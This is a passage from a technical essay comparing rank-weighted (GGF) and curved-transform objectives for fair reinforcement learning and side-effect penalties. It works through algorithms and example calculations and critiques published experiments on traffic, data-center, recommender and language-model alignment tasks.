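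A plain sum avoids this problem because Ann's first loss adds the same amount to every continuation, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Under rank weights, that loss affects who is worse off later, much as Eve's loss did in the choice between plans C and D. The agent can stay consistent here by recording past losses and ranking people by their past and future losses combined. In state 3, the later losses are one step closer, so Ann's loss of 3 counts as 3/0.9 = 3.33, and harming her a third of the time is again best.

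An agent that uses a lottery needs more than a record of losses. Suppose it flips the coin from the first example and the coin picks Ann. Nobody has lost anything yet, but Ann's expected loss is now 10 and the penalty is 6.67. Deciding to flip again would bring the penalty back to 5. If flipping had no downside, an agent that recalculated after every flip would keep flipping and never act. To avoid this, it has to commit to the first result or count the risk Ben already faced in the first flip. An agent that penalises realised losses doesn't have this problem, because another flip leaves the average penalty at 6.67.

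Judging policies by their long-run average per step also removes the dependence on the starting state. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* proves this for problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good. In the example, harming Ann half the time is then best from all three states. A discount factor near 1 gives nearly the same result. At 0.99, the best chance from state 1 is 0.485.

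This remedy has a serious drawback for a penalty on harm. The long-run average treats all starts alike because it gives no weight to anything that happens only once, so Ann's loss of 3 in state 1 doesn't count, and a loss of 3,000 wouldn't either.

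## Training a policy on a rank-weighted objective

If an agent has a complete model of how its actions affect the world, it can directly compute a policy that minimizes the rank-weighted penalty. Otherwise it has to learn by trial and error, and researchers have adapted several standard learning algorithms for this. Nearly all of their papers maximize the GGF of users' returns, which is the same problem as minimizing the penalty with the signs reversed.

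### Linear programming with a known model

If the weights apply to expected losses, an agent with a complete model can use linear programming, which minimizes a linear formula under linear constraints. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng took this approach in 2013 for discounted rewards. One way to write such a program is to describe the policy by how often it takes each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. For every state s′, the visits have to add up:

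sum of x(s′, a) over all a = P(start in s′) + γ × sum of x(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a) over all s and a

Let Hᵢ be bystander i's expected loss. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of x(s, a) times the loss that action a in state s causes bystander i, so it is linear in x.

The sorted losses seem harder to make linear, but the running totals solve this. The penalty is a sum of running totals Tₖ with coefficients wₖ − wₖ₊₁ (and wₙ for the last), and each Tₖ is the lowest value of a threshold formula. The program therefore minimizes

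sum over k of (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) × (k × rₖ + e₁ₖ + e₂ₖ + … + eₙₖ)

where each eᵢₖ is at least Hᵢ − rₖ and at least zero. Because the weights fall, no coefficient is negative, and minimizing the whole formula brings every bracket down to Tₖ without any sorting. The solution gives the policy: in state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

In the earlier example, Ann loses 3 in state 1, and the agent then has to make either Ann or Ben lose 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses add up to 9. If x is Ann's part of those 9, she loses 3 + x and Ben loses 9 − x. With weights of 5/9 on the larger loss and 4/9 on the smaller, the penalty is 1/9 of the larger loss plus 4/9 of the total. The total is always 12, so the penalty is lowest when the larger loss is as small as possible. This happens at x = 3, where both lose 6. Ann's share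 of the later losses is then 3/9, which matches the one third in the earlier table.

With 1,000 states, five actions and 16 bystanders, this program has 5,288 variables and 1,272 constraints, not counting the nonnegativity constraints on some variables. Writing out every possible assignment of the weights would instead take about 21 trillion constraints.

To penalize side effects measured as shortfalls below a baseline, the designer can require Hᵢ to be at least the baseline minus the person's expected return, and at least zero. The designer can also weigh the agent's task reward against the penalty within the program, because that reward is also linear in x.

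Using squared losses instead keeps the same constraints and makes the problem a quadratic program. Standard software can solve that too, so ease of computation is a weak reason to prefer rank weights here. Neither program can handle realised losses, because x records only how often things happen on average, not which losses fall on the same person in the same run.

### Learning a vector of values

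*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* notes that linear programming requires known transitions and rewards, and adapts three standard algorithms to problems where the agent has to discover both.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the return the agent can expect after each action. Training compares the estimate for an action with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

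The network can't bootstrap if it estimates only the GGF, because the GGF of a total is not the total of the GGFs. Suppose two users receive (10, 0) now and (0, 10) later, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Each reward has a GGF of 3.33, which makes 6.67, but the total of (10, 10) has a GGF of 10. The adapted algorithm, GGF-DQN, therefore estimates a separate return for every user and action. Its target for the whole list is

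rewards just received + γ × estimated returns of the next action a*

where a* is the action that gives this list the highest GGF. The agent applies the weights only when it chooses an action, and the estimates themselves stay additive.

Ideally, the agent would choose a* by averaging over all the states it might have reached, but that is hard to compute, so GGF-DQN uses only the state it did reach. By Jensen's inequality, GGF-DQN then maximizes a lower bound on the intended objective, which for losses corresponds to minimizing an upper bound on the penalty.

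Judging each state separately can raise expected losses. Suppose the agent ends up in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can make Ann lose 10 or make Ann and Ben lose 6 each. In the second, it can make Ben lose 10 or make both lose 6. If it judges each state separately, it chooses the losses of 6 both times, because the penalty is 6 instead of 6.67. If it plans for both states together, it hurts only Ann in the first and only Ben in the second, which gives expected losses of 5 each and a penalty of 5. A designer who cares about realised losses would prefer GGF-DQN's choice of 6 each, because under the other plan someone loses 10 whichever state comes up.

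GGF-DQN also takes a fixed action in each state, so it can't learn the random policies that are sometimes best for expected returns.

### Weighting each person's gradient

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights in a neural network. The gradient of an objective is the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest, so the agent reduces a penalty by taking a small step in the opposite direction.

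For a rank-weighted penalty, the gradient is simple. As long as nobody changes places in the sorted list, the penalty is an ordinary weighted sum of people's losses, and small changes in θ leave the weights alone. We can therefore differentiate each loss separately:

gradient of penalty = sum over people of (weight of the person's rank) × (gradient of the person's loss)

In standard theory, the gradient of each person's loss is the average of A × ∇log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of the action taken and A is its advantage, meaning how much higher that person's loss is after this action than it usually is from the same state. Because this gradient is linear in A, the agent can first combine everyone's advantages into one number and then train as usual.

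Suppose an action makes Ann's loss 2 lower than usual and Ben's 3 higher, and the weights are 2/3 for whoever ranks first and 1/3 for the other. If Ann ranks first, the weighted sum is −4/3 + 1 = −0.33, and the agent becomes more likely to take the action. If Ben ranks first, the sum is −2/3 + 2 = 1.33, and the agent becomes less likely to take it.

GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO do this with welfare instead of losses. Both are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates returns, and PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy. Each update works as follows:

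1. The agent runs its current policy and stores the starting states and every user's rewards.
2. The critic estimates every user's return from the starting states, and the agent averages these estimates.
3. The agent sorts the users by average return and gives the largest weight to the lowest.
4. It weights the users' gradients accordingly, adds them and updates the actor.

Unlike GGF-DQN, this method directly optimizes the GGF of expected returns and can produce a stochastic policy. It also ranks users by their expected returns from the starting states, so each user's weight stays the same throughout a run. GGF-DQN re-ranks users in each state by their expected future returns, so it can favor a user who is ahead overall but expected to receive less from that state on.

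With a curved transform f, the same derivation gives

gradient of penalty = sum over people of f′(person's loss) × (gradient of the person's loss)

so only the multipliers differ. For squares, the multiplier is twice the loss. The table shows what happens as Ben's loss passes Ann's loss of 10, while Eve's loss stays at 2. The multipliers are scaled so that Eve's is 1.

| Ben's loss | Gini weights: Ann, Ben, Eve | Squares: Ann, Ben, Eve |
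|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 |
| 9.9 | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 4.95, 1 |
| 10.1 | 3, 5, 1 | 5, 5.05, 1 |

When Ben's loss is 6, the two rules push the policy in the same direction. As his loss grows, that direction changes smoothly under squares, but under Gini weights it jumps when his loss passes Ann's.

When the critic misestimates losses, rank weights change only if the error changes the order, whereas under squares a 10% error in someone's loss changes that person's multiplier by 10%. Near a tie, a small error can swap two people's rank weights but barely changes their multipliers under squares. If noise swaps the rank weights about half the time, both people get roughly the average of the two weights over many updates, which is reasonable for people whose losses are almost equal.

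Rank weights also limit the size of the update, because they always sum to one. If the objective squares the losses instead, losses in the thousands produce gradient multipliers in the thousands, and the designer has to rescale the losses or reduce the step size.

### What happens at ties

When two losses are exactly equal, the penalty has a kink and no gradient. The weights for either order still give a subgradient, but a step against it doesn't always reduce the penalty.

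Suppose either Ann or Ben has to lose 10, and the only parameter is the probability θ that it is Ann. Their expected losses are 10θ and 10(1 − θ). With a weight of 2/3 on the larger expected loss and 1/3 on the smaller, the slope of the penalty is 10/3 when θ is above 1/2 and −10/3 when it is below, so it doesn't shrink as θ approaches the best value of 1/2. If the agent starts at θ = 0.61 and uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, θ moves to 0.577, 0.543 and 0.51, then alternates between 0.477 and 0.51 forever. The penalty at these two values is 5.08 and 5.03, slightly above the minimum of 5.

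Starting exactly at 1/2 doesn't help if the sorting routine lists Ann first whenever two people tie. She then gets the larger weight, θ drops to 0.467, and the penalty rises to 5.11. Giving tied people the average of their weights avoids this, because the two slopes cancel and the agent stays at 1/2. Averaging also treats Ann and Ben impartially.

With squared losses, the slope is 400(θ − 1/2), which does shrink near the best value. At a step size of 0.001, each update removes 40% of the remaining gap, and θ is within 0.001 of 1/2 after ten updates. But at a step size of 0.01, which was harmless with rank weights, each update overshoots and triples the gap.

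A rule that favors equal losses drives policies toward ties, so ties are not rare. The usual remedy is to make the steps smaller as training goes on. This guarantees convergence for convex problems such as this one, but neither family of rules has that guarantee for neural networks.

### The 2020 experiments

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* tested the three algorithms in the simulations that Yu and colleagues later used for importance weights:

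- **Species conservation (two users).** The agent manages the otters and abalone for ten simulated years. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poaching, do half of each of the last two, or do nothing. Each species' reward is its density.
- **Traffic lights (four users).** The agent chooses which lanes get a green light at a junction with eight lanes, two in each direction. Each direction's reward is minus its waiting time.
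- **Data center (16 users).** The agent divides bandwidth among 16 computers. Each computer's reward is its bandwidth, less a penalty for long queues.

All three simulations used halving weights. Results are averaged over 50 training runs for the first two and 20 for the data center, which was run with only A2C and PPO because its actions are continuous.

In every comparison, the GGF version of an algorithm had a higher GGF score than the ordinary version. This mostly shows that the training worked, since the GGF agents were maximizing that score. Two measures they weren't trained on are more informative. The GGF versions had a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and in the conservation task the species with the lower density also did better under them.

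The ordinary versions did better on the plain average, which they maximize. At the traffic junction, the paper describes the GGF versions' loss in average waiting time as limited. By the end of training, all six learned controllers had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle of lights with timing tuned over many simulations, and GGF-PPO had the best GGF score.

GGF-DQN did well in the conservation task but did worse than the other two algorithms at the junction. The paper suggests that the junction task needs random policies, which GGF-DQN can't learn. But ordinary DQN also tended to have a worse average than algorithms with random policies, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with fairness.

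The paper also examined how far a policy trained with a discount factor falls short when the designer wants the best long-run average reward per step. It proves that the shortfall in the GGF shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The bound depends on σ, which roughly measures how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behavior. If σ is 5 for both policies being compared, the shortfall is at most 0.11 times a constant that reflects the size of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99, and at most 0.0001 times that constant at 0.99999. At the junction, GGF-PPO did about equally well with both discount factors.

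These experiments don't show whether rank weights work better than curved transforms, because every baseline maximized the plain average. An agent trained on logarithms or squares might have done just as well. Weights that halve at each rank are also an extreme choice for 16 users. The worst-off computer has about half of the total weight and the best-off has 1/65,535, so the data-center results are better evidence about near-maximin rules than about milder weights. In all three simulations, the users' welfare was the whole task, whereas a side-effect penalty competes with a task reward.

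### Learning policies for many sets of weights

A designer who isn't sure which weights to use would have to retrain GGF-PPO for each set. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2025 and as a preprint in 2026, instead trains one network that takes the weights as an input. The designer can then see how the agent behaves under different weights after training.

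The method builds on the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are each best for some fixed weighted sum of the users' returns. Earlier algorithms can learn this set, which is useful if it contains the best policy for every GGF. It does so only if the agent can randomise, a condition missing from the paper's claim.

Suppose an agent's three fixed policies cause two people losses of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). With a weight of 2/3 on the larger loss and 1/3 on the smaller, the penalties are 6.67, 6.67 and 6, so the third policy is best. If each person instead has a fixed weight, and the weights sum to 1, the third policy is never best, because its weighted sum is always 6 and one of the first two always has a weighted sum of 5 or less.

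The paper's proof fails because it fixes which person gets which weight and takes the policy that is best for that weighted sum. If Ann's loss has the weight 2/3, that policy puts all the harm on Ben. Ben then has the larger loss, so his loss gets the weight 2/3 instead. The penalty is 6.67, which makes the policy one of the two worst.

The claim holds if the agent can randomize between policies. Any average of two achievable lists of expected losses is then also achievable, and the rank-weighted penalty is the largest of the weighted sums given by the different assignments of the weights. The minimax theorem therefore implies that the list with the lowest penalty also minimizes some average of those sums. In the example, mixing the first two policies equally gives (5, 5), with a penalty of 5. This mixture is also best for equal weights, which are the average of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).

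But (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same sum, so an algorithm that looks for the best policy under equal weights could return either of them, and it would still have to find the right mixture of the two. If the penalty applies to realised losses, the claim fails even when randomising is allowed, because (6, 6) then has a lower penalty than the mixture.

The paper proposes three algorithms, including F-MDQ and FN-MDQ. F-MDQ is similar to GGF-DQN but takes the weights as an input and trains on many randomly drawn sets of them. FN-MDQ also records what each user has received so far. In the paper's example, one user has received 10 and the other 0, and the agent can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the other, (5, 5) scores higher if only the additions count (5 against 2), but (0, 10) scores higher if the totals count (10 against 7).

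FNS-MDQ adds random actions, but its update, as printed, scores each action separately and then averages the scores. With these weights, an equal mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) would get 2 instead of 5. This gives the agent no reason to randomise for fairness, and any improvement may have other causes, such as better exploration.

The paper compared these algorithms with three that learn sets of policies without a fairness rule, using five runs per test. The tasks were species conservation, collecting three kinds of resource on a five-by-five grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. The new algorithms had the highest GGF scores in all three tasks.

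The paper also reports hypervolume, the size of the region of returns that a set of policies covers. This measures the policies' variety and quality, not their fairness. On the resource grid, FNS-MDQ scored 24.4, against 17.5 for the best of the three older algorithms. In the advertising task it scored 10.62 against 10.55, with a spread of about 2 for each, so there was no clear difference.

Another test gave the conservation agent weights that weren't used in its training: (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The new algorithms produced more balanced densities than the algorithm they build on. But GGF assigns weights by rank, from largest to smallest, so the first set is equivalent to the third, and the second gives the plain average. The test therefore covers only one set of strictly decreasing weights.

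Another approach avoids choosing weights. In 2024, Michailidis and colleagues proposed a network that learns policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. The designer must still choose among them.

### Adjusting a policy after training

Retraining may be impractical if an agent is already in use. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* leaves the trained policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities while it runs. An additional network, QFair, estimates how much each action will raise the final GGF. The agent then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

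(original probability of a) × e^(λ × QFair's score for a)

If λ is zero, the action probabilities don't change. As λ grows, the agent takes the action with the best score more often. The paper derives this formula by maximizing the estimated gain in welfare while limiting how far the new probabilities can move from the old ones.

To train QFair, the designer runs the original policy with some random actions mixed in and keeps a running total for each user. The reward at each step is the change in the GGF of these totals. With totals of (10, 2) and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, one more unit for the first user adds 0.33 and one more for the second adds 0.67. Over a whole run, the rewards sum to the GGF of the final totals.

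Averaged over many runs, that is the expected welfare of realised returns, the objective the paper argues against. That may be an advantage for irreversible harms.

Two features limit how well the method could protect a bystander. First, it can only reweight actions the original policy already takes, so it cannot introduce an action that the policy never takes. Suppose two actions score −1 and 1, and λ is 2. If the original policy takes the better action 10% of the time, the adjusted policy takes it 86% of the time. If the original policy takes it 0.1% of the time, the adjusted policy takes it only 5% of the time.

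Second, the method rescales the scores in each state to have the same mean and spread. With two actions, the scores are always −1 and 1, whether the harmful action delays someone by a minute or ruins them. A penalty for concentrated harm should differ greatly between these cases.

The paper compares ordinary, adjusted ("shaped") and GGF-trained versions of three algorithms. In the species conservation simulation (20 runs), the shaped versions had the lowest inequality and the highest minimum density. In the other two simulations, the agent collects three resources in a four-room maze (ten runs) or harvests four crops that regrow at different rates (five runs). The table shows the total reward and the worst-off user's reward for these two.

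| Version | Four rooms: total | Four rooms: worst off | Harvest: total | Harvest: worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290.0 | 0.03 | 700.3 | 0.01 |
| Shaped PPO | 296.5 | 0.22 | 804.1 | 0.03 |
| GGF-PPO | 280.1 | 57.05 | 483.1 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 281.2 | 0.18 | 599.8 | 0.01 |
| Shaped A2C | 269.2 | 0.33 | 695.0 | 0.02 |
| GGF-A2C | 257.2 | 2.79 | 613.5 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 286.4 | 0.31 | 529.9 | 0.09 |
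| Shaped DQN | 287.4 | 0.25 | 638.9 | 0.22 |
| GGF-DQN | 285.8 | 0.24 | 618.9 | 0.05 |

In the harvest task, the shaped policies had higher totals and less overall inequality than the ordinary versions, and the paper describes them as both fair and efficient. But the worst-off crop still yielded almost nothing, probably because QFair estimates what will happen if something close to the original policy takes over after the next action. If that policy never goes near a crop, one step toward the crop gains nothing.

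GGF training didn't reliably protect the worst off either. Only GGF-PPO did so in both tasks, and it reduced the total by 3% in the maze and 31% in the harvest. A large weight has little effect on a gradient that is close to zero, so if the agent hardly ever collects a certain crop during training, it can't learn to collect more. Curved transforms have the same problem. A fair objective may not produce a fair policy, so a designer should check each bystander's loss directly.

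An agent that used the adjustment as a side-effect penalty would also have to observe every bystander's losses while it runs. This is easy in a simulation that reports each crop's yield separately, but much harder with people in a street.

### Ranking outcomes instead of people

*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with the same formula but ranks outcomes rather than people. It samples several outcomes of one policy, sorts them by a single reward, and weights them by rank. Putting all the weight on the lowest rewards teaches the agent to avoid bad outcomes, while putting it all on the highest teaches it to produce at least one very good outcome in several attempts.

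The method measures how much a sample matters by comparing the average rank-weighted score of groups that include it with the average for groups without it. Suppose the agent samples rewards of 1, 5 and 9, and the score of any pair is its lower reward. Both pairs that include the 1 score 1, and the pair without it scores 5, so the 1 gets a value of 1 − 5 = −4. The 5 and the 9 each get 3 − 1 = 2. The agent then becomes less likely to repeat what led to the 1 and more likely to repeat what led to the other two. Parmas and colleagues prove that these values give the correct gradient on average, and calculating them for about 10,000 samples takes about a millisecond.

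Weighting the sorted samples of a single reward doesn't protect one person from bearing all the loss. If the reward is minus the total loss, a plan that always makes Ann lose 10 gets the same score as one that always makes Ann and Ben lose 5 each, whatever the weights.

The method could still complement a rank-weighted penalty on realised losses. That penalty's weights on people discourage concentrated harm but not shared risk, since it averages 5 both when two people always lose 5 each and when a coin flip decides whether both lose 10 or neither loses anything. Adding weights on runs would discourage shared risk too. Suppose the agent computes the penalty in each of two sampled runs, then gives the worse run a weight of 2/3 and the better one 1/3. The coin flip's penalty now averages 5.83, while the certain plan's stays at 5.

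The samples could also be the losses of bystanders drawn at random. If outcomes are certain, an objective that counts only the larger of two such losses is exactly the Gini-weighted penalty. This could suit an agent that affects too many people to estimate each person's loss separately.

Parmas and colleagues mainly tested the opposite use, rewarding the best outcomes. They trained two language models on mathematics problems, counting the best two of every four answers. The chance that at least one of 256 answers was correct was 9.2 percentage points higher for one model and 2.2 points higher for the other than with GRPO, a common training method that maximizes the average reward.

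A smaller test, more relevant to harm, estimated the gradient of the mean of the worst 20% of outcomes in a problem where the exact gradient can be calculated. Sorting larger groups of samples brought the average estimate closer to the true gradient but made individual estimates noisier. A designer who focuses the penalty on rare, severe outcomes will therefore probably need more samples.

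## Experiments that set rank weights beside curved transforms

The 2020 experiments with GGF training compared rank weights only with the plain average. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested both rank weights and a curved transform on some of the same tasks. There, several agents each control part of a system, such as one junction in a road network, and should together treat all users fairly.

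The rank-weighted agents maximize the GGF with halving weights. The others maximize α-fairness, which transforms each user's expected return x and adds the results:

U(x) = x^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log x if α = 1

A larger α gives more priority to the worse off. The paper sets α to 0.9, which makes the transform close to a logarithm. It trains each rule with an ordinary network and with its own design, SOTO. One part of a SOTO network learns to serve the agent's own users, and another part uses the first part's output to pursue everyone's welfare.

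### Halving weights against α-fairness

In the Job Scheduling task, users (apparently four, judging by the totals) compete for a shared resource. The table gives averages over the last 50 episodes of five training runs in which all agents exchanged information.

| Training objective | Total use | Worst-off user | Best-off user | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
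| Halving weights, ordinary network | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Halving weights, SOTO | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| α-fairness, ordinary network | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| α-fairness, SOTO | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Halving weights left the worst-off user with 0.20 instead of 0.16 and roughly halved the coefficient of variation. The 0.04 difference is about as large as the spread the paper reports for each of the two values, so it is weak evidence even for this task.

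The two rules also differ in how strongly they favor equality. Suppose three of four users get 1 each and the fourth gets less. The next table shows, for each rule, the equal share per user that would score the same as this unequal split. A lower number means that more of the total can be given up for equality under that rule.

| Fourth user gets | Halving weights | α-fairness, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
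| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Halving weights are the stricter rule unless the fourth user gets less than about 4% of what the others get. In Job Scheduling, the worst-off user under α-fairness got about half as much as the best-off, so we would expect halving weights to produce more equal results there. An α of about 3.5 would have matched the halving weights in the first row of the table. Because the experiment compares a strict rule with a milder one, we can conclude little from its results about rank weights and curved transforms in general.

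The information available to the agents mattered more than the rule they used. When SOTO agents could exchange information only with their neighbors, the worst-off user got 0.02 under halving weights and nothing under α-fairness. Under α-fairness, the best-off user got 0.89, almost as much as when every agent optimized only its own utility.

The paper also tested both rules on Matthew Effect, a game in which ten characters collect resources and become larger and faster with each one, so an early lead grows. The results appear only in plots. SOTO did better than the ordinary network under both rules. With halving weights, it also beat FEN, an earlier method that trains agents to even out their returns, on total income, lowest income and inequality, measured by the coefficient of variation. With α-fairness, it could beat FEN on total and lowest income but not on inequality.

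In a variant of this game, one of the three resources was available to only two of the ten characters. The α-fair agents let those two collect a lot of it. This made incomes less equal but took none of the resource from the other eight, who could not collect it. The agents would fail a test that measured only equality.

The traffic and data-center tasks would have been closer to a penalty for harm, because their rewards are negative and measure things like waiting time. The paper tested only rank weights on them, since α-fairness needs positive returns. But it could have tested a different curved transform by squaring each user's waiting time and minimizing the sum.

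### Scoring a rule by its own measure

Do and Usunier compared the two families on a much larger scale, in recommender systems that rank items for users. A user's utility depends on how well the top items suit them, and an item's exposure depends on how often users are likely to see it. The system maximizes

(1 − λ) × welfare of users + λ × welfare of items

and varying λ produces a curve of trade-offs between the two sides. In the rank-weighted version, each welfare term is a GGF. In the curved version, it is a sum of powers or logarithms.

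The experiments used music data from Last.fm (about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists) and film ratings from MovieLens (15,000 users and 15,000 films). One test measured the trade-off between users' total utility and the Gini index of item exposure. Another replaced total utility with the utility of the worst-off 25% or 50% of users. Tests on friend recommendations for 13,000 Twitter users measured the trade-off between total utility and either the Gini index or the utility of the worst-off 25%.

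Rank weights gave the best trade-offs on all three data sets. Do and Usunier expected this because the criteria "exactly correspond to the optimization of a GGF". Total exposure is fixed, so maximizing the GGF of exposure with Gini weights is the same as minimizing its Gini index. Maximizing a GGF with all the weight on the worst-off quarter maximizes that quarter's utility.

A policy's top score on the measure it was given to optimize shows that the algorithm found a good solution, but not that the measure was the right one. The choice of measure can change which plan an agent picks. At s = 4, an agent with Gini weights chooses plan A, in which one person loses 10 and the other four lose nothing, while an agent with squared losses chooses plan B, in which all five people lose 4.

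| Measure | Agent with Gini weights | Agent with squares | Better agent by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini-weighted penalty | 3.6 | 4 | Gini weights |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 80 | Squares |
| Total loss | 10 | 20 | Gini weights |
| Largest loss | 10 | 4 | Squares |

Each agent scores best on its own measure. The other two measures also conflict, because milder rules do better on the total and stricter rules do better on the largest loss.

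The coefficient of variation (CV) looks neutral, but it favors squares. For n people,

sum of squares = total²/n × (1 + CV²)

so if the total is fixed, minimizing the sum of squares also minimizes the CV. This didn't bias the Job Scheduling results, where neither rule used squares. It would if a designer compared Gini weights with squared losses.

The curved baseline also had fewer settings to choose from in the music and film tests. Do and Usunier tried exponents of −2, 0 (the logarithm) and 1 for users but only the logarithm for items, following earlier recommendations. They note that the baselines still did reasonably well. That may be the more useful finding for a designer, because the curved rule did well on criteria it wasn't built for.

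In their experiments, the rank-weighted runs took five to ten times as many iterations as the curved ones, with a similar amount of computation per iteration, because the GGF has kinks. With a smooth objective, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, but with the GGF it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. Reducing the bound to a tenth with the GGF therefore takes a hundred times as many iterations, rather than ten times as many.

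To get even this guarantee, Do and Usunier replaced the GGF with a smooth approximation and made it more accurate as the run went on. A simpler method that used the weights for the current order got stuck below the best score on the Last.fm data but reached the best score on MovieLens, though more slowly.

### Recent tests without rank weights

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained small language models to answer survey questions in a way that suits several groups at once. In one data set the groups are countries, and in the other they are US demographic groups, such as conservatives or people in the South. The model gives one answer for everyone, either as probabilities for the answer options or as a ranking of them. Each group's reward, between 0 and 1, measures how close this answer is to a prediction of the group's views.

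They compared three ways to combine the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum and their own rule, APPA. If rewards are already almost equal, APPA also uses the average. Otherwise it uses

combined reward = log of the average of e^(α_g × r_g)

where r_g is group g's reward. The numbers α_g are positive, add up to one and are larger for groups with lower rewards in the past. If one group's past reward is 0.1 below another's, its α_g is 2.7 times as large.

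APPA uses a curved transform rather than rank weights, so its results can't show how well rank weights would have done. Its curve favors better-off groups. For example, if two groups both have α_g = 0.5 and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the better-off group gets 57% of the weight in the next update. APPA prioritizes groups that have fallen behind through α_g, which depends on the size of the gap between the groups' past rewards, not on their rank.

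Each cell in the table gives the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group.

| Groups and form of answer | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Countries, probabilities | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
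| US groups, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |

APPA did best on both scores in the first three rows. The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 28% for the worst-off group over the average rule, comes from the third row. The results for US groups are mixed. When Qwen3-0.6B gave probabilities for them, the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). The paper reports no error bars, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

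Training on the minimum didn't reliably give the highest minimum. In the first row, it did slightly worse for the worst-off group than training on the average. This may be because the rule seems to take the lowest reward on each question, while the final score averages each group's rewards over all questions before taking the lowest. This is the same as the difference between realised and expected losses.

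The measure of inequality raises a similar problem. Srewa and colleagues use a fairness index, 1/(1 + CV²), calculated for each question and then averaged. It also determines when APPA switches to the plain average. For Gemma-2-2B with countries and probabilities, the index rose from 0.939 before training to 0.999 with APPA, while the gap between the average group and the worst-off group widened from 0.010 to 0.018. The model therefore became fairer by the index but less fair by the gap, although every group shown in the paper's country-by-country plot gained.

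Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared α-fairness with the plain sum and with an earlier method based on logarithms, but did not test rank weights or the minimum. They used two games about shared resources. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, while others can keep picking.

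They tried α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and reported total apples and the Gini index. The index is a fairer test here than in the recommender experiments because none of these agents trained on it. In the plots, a larger α generally made results more equal. In Common Harvest, α-fair agents collected slightly more apples than agents trained on the sum. In CleanUp, their advantage in apples was minimal, and the earlier logarithmic method seemed to do better. The shading shows variation within a stretch of training, not between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable these differences are.

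Training became unstable when α was above 1. Xu and colleagues explain that agents who are doing well then get almost no weight, so progress depends on the agents who are learning worst. At α = 1.5, an agent with ten times another's return gets about 1/32 of the other's weight. Steep rank weights could cause the same problem. If each user's weight is half that of the next worse-off user, the best-off of ten users gets 1/512 of the worst-off user's weight.

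### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with rules of equal strength. For a lone victim among n bystanders, a power mean with exponent p matches rank weights when

p = log n / log(1/w₁)

With five bystanders, this gives the earlier exponent of 1.58 for Gini weights. With 16 bystanders, the matching exponent is 1.31 for Gini weights and 4 for halving weights, so the designer has to recalculate the exponent for each group size.

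Rules that score plans A and B equally can still rank other plans differently, and those differences show the effect of choosing one family over the other. For example, reducing a lone victim's loss from 10 to 9 justifies a loss of at most 1.29 for one of the four unharmed people under Gini weights, but up to about 3 under an exponent of 1.58. A test should include choices where the rules agree and choices where they differ, and check whether trained agents switch plans at the thresholds the formulas imply.

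The results should list every bystander's loss from largest to smallest, both for each run and on average. An inequality index can be low even when one person in a large group is badly harmed. If 99 of 100 people get equal shares and one gets nothing, the coefficient of variation is 0.10, the same as the best result in the Job Scheduling table.

Lorenz dominance, which compares running totals, is neutral between the two families because its rankings hold under any increasing convex transform and under any falling weights. If another available policy dominates a trained one, training failed to find an optimum, because no available policy can dominate one that is exactly optimal under strictly falling positive weights or under a strictly increasing and strictly convex transform. If the running totals cross, the experiment can show which trade-off each rule makes, but people still have to judge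 which trade-off is better.

To separate the effects of the rule from those of training, researchers should use a task small enough to solve exactly, by linear programming for rank weights and convex programming for powers. They should also tune the step size separately for each rule.

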